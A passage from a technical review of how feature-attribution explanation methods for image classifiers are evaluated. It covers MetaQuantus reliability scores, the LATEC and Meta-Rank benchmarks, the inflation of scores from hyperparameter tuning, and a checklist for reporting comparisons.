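| Random Logit | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Relevance Mass Accuracy | 0.58 ± 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Complexity | 0.56 ± 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
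| Pointing Game | 0.54 ± 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | 0.48 ± 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

Pixel-Flipping's lead over Faithfulness Correlation is more than twice either spread. Pixel-Flipping also scored higher on both tests for three sets of smaller images, so this difference looks real. Relevance Mass Accuracy leads the Pointing Game by only 0.04, no larger than either spread, and the Pointing Game did better on all three other datasets.

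### Reading the combined score

A score of 0.48 is about what a metric with no information would get. Hedström and colleagues tested a dummy metric that always returns the same scores. Because it is perfectly stable and never reacts, it scores 1, 0, 1 and 0 on the four parts, and 0.50 overall.

A random number generator should do nearly as well. Its *p*-values would average 0.5, it would keep a method's rank a third of the time when there are three methods, and half of its scores would get worse by chance. The four parts would average 0.46. With noise on the images, Faithfulness Correlation scored 0.52, 0.55, 0.34 and 0.47 on these parts. On ImageNet, with these settings, its results can't be distinguished from random numbers. Faithfulness Correlation did react to disruption on handwritten digits, where there were five times as many images, but it kept a method's rank only 19% of the time,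 close to the 17% expected by chance.

Hedström and colleagues tried Faithfulness Correlation with 12 combinations of replacement value and number of pixels. The combined scores hardly differed, although earlier studies had found that such settings matter a lot. This similarity doesn't establish that the metric is robust to these settings, because the combined scores will also be similar if every combination is mostly noise.

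The Pointing Game has a different problem. On digits and clothing images, changing the weights gave it exactly the same results as the dummy: 1, 0, 1 and 0. The researchers attribute this to large object masks, which a map can hit even after disruption. The scoring rule probably contributes, because the Pointing Game returns only a hit or a miss, and an unchanged score doesn't count as worse. The metric did better on digits pasted onto photographs, where the masks were smaller.

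Using *p*-values to measure stability is also questionable. If a minor change moves scores up and down at random, with no overall shift, the *p*-values average about 0.5 no matter how large the movements are. But even a tiny shift in one direction can bring them close to zero. The Complexity metric kept every method's rank on ImageNet but got only 0.17 for stability of scores when the images were noisy, presumably because noise made all the maps very slightly more complex. The result also depends on sample size, because more images make the same small shift easier to detect.

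### A metric that passes without looking at the map

A metric can meet both requirements, resistance to noise and reaction to disruption, without measuring the quality of a map. For example, a metric could ignore the map and return the model's confidence in the original class, plus a small fixed bonus for each attribution method. A minor change barely affects the confidence, and the bonuses keep the ranking the same. A disruptive change makes the model predict another class, so its confidence in the original one almost always falls. Three of the four parts of the score would be close to 1, so even with a zero for the fourth, the metric would score about 0.75, more than any real metric in the table.

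Real metrics may benefit from this to some extent. Pixel-Flipping adds up the model's outputs, so part of the change in its score under disruption may come from the model's lower confidence rather than a worse map.

It is also unclear why a faithfulness score should get worse when noise ruins the network, since a faithful method should produce a faithful map of the ruined network too. Hedström and colleagues assume an ideal metric would score the original maps higher than the disrupted ones, but they acknowledge this may not always hold in practice. They also warn that a reliable metric isn't necessarily valid, and that users could misinterpret the results.

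They also used the four parts to test whether metrics in the same group measure the same thing. Metrics in the same group had more similar parts than metrics in different groups, which they contrast with the weak correlations that Tomsett and colleagues found. But the two findings are compatible, because two metrics can be equally stable and reactive and still rank attribution methods differently.

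### Comparing a map with its reverse

In *Evaluate with the Inverse*, Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025) propose a refinement that scores each map twice, once as it is and once with its ranking reversed, and subtracts the second score from the first. Reversing the ranking changes a map with values of 0.1, −0.1, 9 and 4 to 4, 9, −0.1 and 0.1. This would detect a metric that ignores the map, because the difference would always be zero.

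The usual alternative is to subtract the score of a random map, but a single random map is a noisy reference. Two tabular datasets were small enough for the researchers to score every possible ranking of the features, up to 3.6 million for a single input. Subtracting the reversed map's score put about 85% of pairs in the same order as the original metric. It took more than six random maps to match this agreement.

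Subtracting the score of the reversed map, rather than that of one random map, raised Pixel-Flipping's combined MetaQuantus score on clothing images from 0.58 to 0.80. Most of the gain came from the metric's reaction to disruption. Reversing the map means removing the least relevant pixels first, so the new score is the difference between the scores for the two removal orders. A fragile image lowers both curves, so much of that effect should cancel out.

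The localisation metrics hardly changed on the same images. Relevance Rank Accuracy went from 0.599 to 0.598 and Relevance Mass Accuracy from 0.585 to 0.587. For Faithfulness Correlation, the reversed map preserved the metric's original order hardly any better than a random one did. Eiras-Franco and colleagues attribute this to the metric itself, which often gives very different results when run twice on the same input, and subtracting one noisy score from another doesn't remove that noise.

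### Changing the model to get more agreement

Another response is to train networks that are more reliable under the test. Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, suspected that rankings vary between images because networks behave erratically when images are partly masked. They trained ResNet-50 networks on five datasets (birds, cars, aircraft, colonoscopy images and embryos) and compared ordinary training with three changes: adding masked images, adding images with deliberately misleading noise, and using focal loss. Focal loss gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently, which reduces the kind of overconfidence that affected the CIFAR-10 results.

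The study ranked 12 attribution methods with eight faithfulness metrics and calculated alpha each time. All three changes together raised alpha by 0.08 on average. Combining masked images with focal loss raised it by 0.07, but the effect varied greatly. On cars, this combination raised alpha from 0.07 to 0.36 for a metric that hides the highlighted region and measures the fall in confidence. For Average Drop, which darkens everything outside that region, alpha fell from 0.61 to 0.50.

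Higher agreement between images didn't always reduce the number of images a benchmark needed. Gomez and Mouchère also estimated what share of the images they would need to find the same top method 95% of the time. With masked images and focal loss, this share fell from 47% to 29% for Grad-CAM and related methods. For methods that alter the image, such as occlusion and RISE, it rose from 70% to 76%, although alpha had increased by 0.11. Alpha takes the whole ranking into account, so it can rise because the rankings from different images match more closely in the lower places, while the top methods remain hard to separate.

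The approach lowered accuracy on birds from 76.6% to 73.9%. It also changes the network, so, as with ROAR, the ranking may not apply to a classifier already in use. The approach suits researchers who can choose the network on which they compare methods.

### Higher agreement on image mosaics

*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* reports much higher alphas for Focus and related metrics, which use mosaics of photographs and don't remove pixels. With a ResNet-50, the alpha for Focus was 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 on 10,000 mosaics from all ImageNet classes. With VGG11, an older and smaller network, the alpha stayed below 0.6, so reliability depends on the network as well as the metric.

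For the four methods that give negative scores, alphas on ImageNet ranged from 0.49 to 0.85 across all the metrics. They were generally higher for the metrics that use negative attribution than for Focus, and the paper counts this as an advantage of those metrics.

Some of that agreement may have little to do with quality. One of the four methods, B-cos, is built into a specially designed network and produces hardly any negative scores. Its specificity, the negative share of the attribution on the wrong photographs, is therefore close to zero on almost every mosaic. A method that always ranks last for this reason raises alpha, much as the edge detector did on CIFAR-10.

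Each metric can also be consistent and still rank methods differently from the others. B-cos did well on Focus and badly on specificity, and no method did well on every metric. The paper acknowledges that a map with a single highlighted pixel could get perfect scores, so a metric's results can agree closely between images even if it gives high scores to useless maps.

### Recent evidence on validity

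A valid faithfulness metric should at least rank random control maps below real ones. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that some existing metrics don't. One, which checks whether removing the relevant pixels lowers the output, failed to separate random maps from real methods. Another crops the image to the smallest rectangle around the top pixels and checks whether the prediction stays the same. It separated them on an image transformer but not on the other networks. The paper proposes a rival metric, so its authors had a reason to look for such failures, but anyone can repeat the check.

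Metrics can also be checked against how well people perform when using the maps, though this measures usefulness rather than faithfulness. Colin and colleagues found that Deletion predicts usefulness poorly, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) later reported that Insertion and μFidelity, a version of Faithfulness Correlation, do no better. These metrics may still measure faithfulness, since a faithful map can be hard to understand.

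Researchers also keep finding more settings that affect the results of removal tests. Besides the replacement value and patch size, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* lists whether the test tracks the model's confidence in the predicted class or in the correct one. The two classes differ whenever the model is wrong, and those images matter most to a developer looking for the cause of an error.

*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes that every new metric come with a standard form giving its sensitivity to settings, its stability and its correlation with related metrics. When metrics disagree, authors would have to state which property they put first and why. The form would make unreliable metrics easier to spot, but a metric could score well on every item and still measure the wrong thing.

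## Can the scores tell us which attribution method is best?

Researchers can use the scores to rule out weak methods for a stated purpose, but the scores rarely show that one method is best, because the top-ranked method changes with the data, the metrics and the way researchers combine the results.

LATEC, the 2024 benchmark by Klein and colleagues, is the broadest attempt at such a ranking. It compares 17 methods on 20 metrics: 11 for faithfulness, 6 for robustness and 3 for complexity. Fourteen of the methods work on any of the networks for a given kind of data, and the other three use the attention weights inside transformers. The benchmark includes three datasets of images, three of 3D medical scans (volumes) and three of point clouds, which represent a shape as points in space. It uses three networks for each dataset, one of them a transformer.

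Not every method works on every network, which leaves 378 combinations of method, network and dataset. Scoring each with 20 metrics gives the 7,560 combinations in the paper. Klein and colleagues published 378,000 scores, or 50 for each of the 7,560 combinations.

LATEC leaves out localisation metrics, which need marked regions, and axiomatic tests, which don't apply to every method. It also has no randomisation metrics or control maps, so it can show that one method scored higher than another, but not that either did better than a map that ignores the model.

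### From scores to ranks

Klein and colleagues call their procedure "aggregate-then-rank":

1. Standardise the scores and take the median over inputs for each network and dataset.
2. Average these medians over all networks and datasets of the same kind, such as images.
3. Rank the methods on each metric.
4. Report the mean, median and standard deviation of each method's ranks, separately for faithfulness, robustness and complexity.

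Ranking avoids adding up scores with different units, and the standard deviation shows how much the metrics disagree. They disagree widely about LRP Attention, for example, which combines LRP with attention weights. On images, its average faithfulness rank was 7.5 out of 17, but it came first on three faithfulness metrics and 16th or 17th on three others, so the average describes it poorly.

If metrics agree on a method, its ranks should vary less across them than random ranks would. Levene's test, which compares the spread of two sets of numbers, was used to check this for each method. On images, the ranks varied significantly less than random ones in only about 27% of cases for Occlusion, gradient×input, Score-CAM and DeepLIFT, but in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP.

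The 73% of rankings that failed the test were not necessarily random, because the test can easily miss moderate agreement when a group has only 3, 6 or 11 metrics. The other 27% passed, but random ranks would pass about 10% of the time at the threshold used, and near-duplicate metrics make agreement more likely. Metrics can also agree because a method scores badly. They agreed about Kernel SHAP largely because it did badly on most of them.

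### How strong is the case for Expected Gradients?

Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many reference inputs, as a first choice in many situations. They write that it "consistently" ranks among the top methods for faithfulness and robustness, but that no method does well on every criterion. None of the 18 earlier studies they reviewed had tested it.

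The table gives its average ranks. The last column gives the average rank that a method would get by chance.

| Data | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images (17 methods) | about 5.7 | 4.2 | 17.0 | 9.0 |
| Volumes (17 methods) | 7.0 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| Point clouds (14 methods) | 8.0 | 7.5 | 10.3 | 7.5 |

The recommendation is reasonable for images and volumes if simplicity doesn't matter. But on point clouds, Expected Gradients was no better than average on any criterion. DeepLIFT SHAP also had a better average faithfulness rank on images, at 4.8.

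Expected Gradients' lead in image robustness depends partly on how many similar metrics LATEC includes. The method came first on all three relative stability metrics but sixth, seventh and ninth on the other three. Its average rank was 1.3 places better than that of the next method, the plain gradient. Counting the three relative stability metrics as one cuts the lead to 0.6 places and puts Guided Backpropagation second.

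For volumes, three faithfulness metrics (Faithfulness Correlation, Faithfulness Estimate and a monotonicity metric) produced exactly the same ranking of all 17 methods, and 12 of the methods are ranked in the order the paper's table lists them. This looks like a software artefact, perhaps because the program ordered tied scores by position. Without these three metrics, DeepLIFT moves from fifth place to first, and gradient×input drops from first to third.

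Results for one kind of data may not carry over to another. LIME had one of the two worst average faithfulness ranks on images, at 14.7 out of 17, but the best on point clouds, at 5.2 out of 14. Klein and colleagues advise against using LIME and Kernel SHAP for high-dimensional data, partly because the results then depend on how the user divides the input into regions.

### Meta-Rank and the 2023 comparison

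Klein and colleagues found that rankings usually carried over between datasets and networks of the same kind, with LRP and methods related to Grad-CAM as exceptions. Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their benchmark, Meta-Rank, compares eight methods on four image datasets and six convolutional networks. It uses only removal tests, which remove either the most or the least relevant pixels first, and ranks the methods separately in each of 26 test cases.

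Two rankings counted as strongly correlated if their rank correlation was above 0.8. Rankings were strongly correlated in 2 of 18 comparisons when only the network changed, in 5 of 18 when only the dataset changed, and in none of 9 when the order of removal was switched. Rankings stayed nearly the same at different stages of training a single network, which suggests that the differences between networks aren't just random noise.

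The two findings may be compatible, because LATEC combines many metrics, which should reduce the variation that Duan and colleagues saw in individual removal tests.

Duan and colleagues also tried ROAD, the removal test designed to make rankings more consistent, on four cases. None of the resulting rankings were strongly correlated. Rong and colleagues, who introduced ROAD, reported an average correlation of 0.58 between the two removal orders without retraining. Duan and colleagues would class that as weak, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

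To combine the 26 rankings, Meta-Rank compares the methods in pairs. If method *p* beats method *q* in a share $P_{pq}$ of the cases, their scores κ should satisfy

$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \log \frac{P_{pq}}{1 - P_{pq}}$$

For example, winning 20 of 26 cases gives a difference of 1.20. Eight methods produce 28 such equations for eight scores, so in general the scores can satisfy them only approximately. The formula has no finite value when one method wins every case, so it needs a correction for that situation.

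| Method | Meta-Rank score |
|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 2.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.07 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.08 |
| Plain gradient | −0.05 |
| LRP | −0.22 |
| Guided Backpropagation | −0.26 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | −0.97 |
| Deconvolution | −3.97 |

The gap of 0.25 between the top two methods corresponds to winning about 56% of the cases, or 14 to 15 out of 26. Twenty-six coin tosses would often split that unevenly, so the leaderboard doesn't establish that gradient×input is better than Integrated Gradients. Deconvolution's last place is much less likely to be due to chance.

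LATEC supports part of this order. On both images and volumes, gradient×input had a better average faithfulness rank than Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, the plain gradient or LRP. But both benchmarks rely heavily on removal tests. Picard and colleagues proved that gradient×input gets the best possible deletion score on a weighted sum when the replacement value is zero, so the benchmarks may agree partly because they share a bias toward gradient×input. Meta-Rank didn't test LATEC's main recommendation, Expected Gradients.

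Stassin and colleagues tested in 2023 whether 14 metrics from four of Quantus's groups agree. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of maps that two metrics rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. They found no two metrics from different groups whose correlation was significant for both networks tested on ImageNet. With only 12 maps to rank and many comparisons to correct for, the study could have missed moderate correlations. Even so, it gives no reason to treat the groups as measurements of one underlying quality.

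No two faithfulness metrics were significantly correlated on every network and dataset. Changing the replacement value sometimes brought τ for Pixel-Flipping below 0.2, so two versions of the same metric put fewer than 60% of pairs in the same order. Selectivity was much more stable, with τ above 0.85 for every pair of replacement values, but it ranked random maps well with a ResNet-50. No faithfulness metric ranked all three control maps badly on every network and dataset.

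### Three rules, three winners

The rule for combining metrics can determine which attribution method ranks first, even when every score is exact. In this example, all four metrics run from 0 to 1, and higher scores are better.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Localisation | Randomisation | Mean score | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | **0.65** | 2.0 |
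| B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.49 | **1.5** |
| C | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 2.5 |

Method A has the highest mean score because its perfect randomisation score makes up for weak faithfulness. Method B has the best mean rank because it comes first on three metrics. Its lead on two of them is only 0.02, but ranks don't reflect the size of a lead. If a method must score at least 0.5 on both faithfulness and randomisation, only method C qualifies, although it has the worst mean rank.

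Mean ranks also depend on which other methods are compared. Suppose X beats Y on three of five metrics, so their mean ranks are 1.4 and 1.6. Now add a method Z that ranks between them on the two metrics Y wins and last on the other three. Y's mean rank stays at 1.6, but X's becomes 1.8, so Y now leads even though neither method's scores have changed. Adding several variants of one method to a comparison can therefore change the order of the others.

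### Requirements and preferences

Giving the six groups of metrics in Quantus equal weight lets a good score in one group make up for a failure in another. For example, a method that always highlights the same blob at the image centre is perfectly robust and often hits the object in the Pointing Game. Those scores would offset its complete failure on randomisation.

It is therefore better to require that an attribution method depend on the model than to count this dependence as one-sixth of a grade. Completeness and stability are requirements only for some purposes, and low complexity is usually a preference. Localisation should count only when researchers know that the model uses the marked region.

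Someone has to set a threshold for each requirement, and a good method may fail if the metric is noisy. With randomisation tests, it is safer to reject only methods that clearly fail.

Weighting every metric equally also favours some criteria over others. Quantus has 12 faithfulness metrics and 3 complexity metrics, so an average over all metrics gives faithfulness four times the weight of complexity. Klein and colleagues avoid some of these problems by ranking methods on each criterion separately, without combining the results into a total.

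### Settings chosen on the scores

Many attribution methods have settings, and searching for good ones can raise a method's score. In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) used Quantus to score 2,592 configurations of LRP and a VGG-13 network. They divided the network into four groups of layers and tried six values of LRP's γ setting in each. They tested every combination with and without "canonisation", which merges the network's normalisation layers into neighbouring layers without changing its output.

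Each metric favoured a different configuration. Robustness depended mainly on γ in the early layers, while scores on the Random Logit test depended mostly on γ in the final, fully connected layers. A claim that "LRP is robust" may therefore hold for only some configurations.

Canonisation could also change the order of methods, even though the network computes the same function before and after it. Pahde and colleagues compared three variants of LRP on EfficientNet-B0. One of them, α2β1, had the best faithfulness score before canonisation (0.29) and the worst after it (0.20).

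Pahde and colleagues wanted to show that settings matter, not to rank LRP against other methods. In a ranking, reporting the best of 2,592 configurations on the images used to choose it would be misleading. If all the configurations were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 3.5 standard errors above the true value. The real inflation would be smaller because similar settings make similar errors, but a method with no settings would have none.

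The usual remedy is to choose settings on one set of images and report scores on another. Two 2026 papers do this, each with 50 validation images and more than 560 test images. *Playing the Network Backward* covers 2,021 configurations across all its methods. For each method, it selects one configuration for localisation and another for faithfulness, tests each once, and reports both results. It also tests its own method on VOC photographs with the settings already selected, but allows the competing methods new ones. Its method still had the highest mass accuracy, at 0.46 against 0.41 for the best competitor.

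Even with these precautions, no method did best on every metric. On an image transformer, the proposed Routing Game did best on mass accuracy, Kernel SHAP on the Pointing Game, an LRP variant for transformers called AttnLRP on Pixel-Flipping, and LRP-γ on Selectivity. Choosing the Routing Game's settings for faithfulness brought its Pixel-Flipping result closer to AttnLRP's, but AttnLRP still did better.

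*Hidden Monotonicity* also uses separate images for tuning, but it tunes only some of the existing methods and leaves others, such as Integrated Gradients, at their default settings. It proposes SplitCAM, which rewrites a network as the difference between two simpler ones before making a map. On VGG-16, SplitCAM scored best on both the Pointing Game and Selectivity, but with different settings and layers for each.

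| Map | Pointing Game (higher is better) | Selectivity (lower) | Pixel-Flipping, first 5% (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitCAM, best Pointing Game setting | 0.938 | 4.71 | 0.165 |
| SplitCAM, best Selectivity setting | 0.836 | 2.73 | 0.300 |
| Random numbers | 0.458 | 3.57 | 0.203 |

The SplitCAM maps that won the Pointing Game did worse than random numbers on both faithfulness scores. A user has to choose one setting, so counting both wins for "SplitCAM" makes the method look better than it is.

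Choosing settings on separate images prevents a method from ranking first through luck, but it doesn't make the search for settings equally thorough for every method or make the metric valid. Klein and colleagues instead chose settings by looking at the maps, to avoid tuning on the scores. This biases the choice towards maps that look plausible.

### When methods really disagree

Different methods often give different maps for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Different maps conflict only if the methods are meant to measure the same thing.

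Sarpong and Commey's 2026 taxonomy describes the question through five choices:

- what counts as an absent feature
- which reference input to compare with
- which path to follow between the reference and the input
- which altered inputs to test
- which quantity to pass back through the network

They conclude that disagreement between methods is informative only when the methods share the relevant choices. A plain gradient and Kernel SHAP measure different things, so their maps are unlikely to match.

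They propose checking an apparent disagreement between two methods in four steps. Researchers first confirm that both methods explain the same output and use the same features. Next, they compare the reference inputs and the definitions of absence. They then measure each method's approximation error with a calculation that takes more compute. Finally, they report a real disagreement only if all of this matches.

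Two methods can differ just because they explain different outputs. For example, if a feature adds the same amount to every class's raw score, a method that explains a class's raw score should give the feature credit, but one that explains the predicted probability should not.

The four steps leave out the path from the reference to the input, which can matter as much as the factors they include. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give different scores to the inputs of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, even with the same output, the same reference and exact calculations. Under the four steps, this would count as a real disagreement, although the methods only follow different paths. Adding the path to the second step would fix this.

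Scores can clearly show which of two methods is better when both approximate the same quantity. For a model with ten features, for instance, researchers can calculate exact Shapley values and see which sampling program comes closer to them in the same computing time. When methods measure different quantities, a metric can only show which one better meets that metric's own criterion.

### Should a benchmark name a winner?

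The best argument for naming an overall winner is that most people who need an attribution map can't test 17 methods, and without a recommendation they will probably choose a familiar one. A ranking based on many networks and metrics is better evidence than popularity or a few attractive pictures. It can also draw attention to neglected methods, as LATEC did for Expected Gradients. Some results are consistent enough to act on, such as deconvolution's poor performance in Meta-Rank.

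The argument against a single ranking is that it hides the choices that produced it. A developer looking for shortcuts and a doctor who needs a stable map may need different methods, and an average score can't identify the right one for each. A well-known leaderboard would also encourage people to design methods for its metrics. Without control maps, even the top-ranked method might be of little use.

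On the current evidence, benchmarks can justify a shortlist of methods for one kind of data and one purpose, but they can't identify the best method overall. Someone explaining an image classifier could reasonably start with Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, based on the LATEC results, then test both on their own network. Those results don't justify preferring either method for point clouds.

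### What a defensible comparison reports

A comparison of attribution methods should start with its purpose, because the purpose determines which metrics a method must do well on. The question "Which method explains best?" has no testable answer until it is narrowed to a specific purpose, such as predicting the effect of covering part of a given image.

Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for papers that use attributions. It covers the model and the output explained, the features, the reference, the definition of absence, the path or sampling plan, the axioms satisfied and the approximation error. It also includes a randomisation test, at least one faithfulness metric and one stability metric, and the known weaknesses that apply. These details let another researcher reproduce the maps and judge whether they suit the question.

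Ranking methods against each other requires more:

- **Metric settings.** Report the version of the software, the patch size, the number of steps, the treatment of negative scores and the rule for ties. Tie rules alone changed the leader of the Pointing Game in *Playing the Network Backward*.
- **Tuning.** State how many configurations each method had and which images decided between them. Report one chosen configuration on all metrics, so that a method can't collect wins from several incompatible versions.
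- **Control maps.** Include random numbers, an edge detector and a centre blob, and treat a metric with suspicion if any of them beats most real methods on a test of faithfulness.
- **Replacement values.** Repeat removal tests with several, such as black, the average colour and a blur, and show each ranking instead of only their average.
- **Spread over images.** Give the distribution of scores as well as the mean, and say how often one method beats the other on the same image. A low Krippendorff's alpha warns that the average ranking may not apply to a particular image.
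- **Several models.** Show the results for each network separately, since an average can hide a reversal.

Significance tests should compare methods on the same images and correct for the number of comparisons. *Playing the Network Backward* does both and marks the methods that the tests can't distinguish from the best one. Klein and colleagues instead compare the ranks that two methods received from different metrics. This treats each metric as independent evidence, although several are near-duplicates, so the differences can look more certain than they are.

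Testing on more images also can't show that a result holds for other networks. With 565 photographs and one transformer, a small difference may be reliable for that transformer but reverse on another. A claim about transformers in general requires testing several and including the variation between them in the uncertainty.
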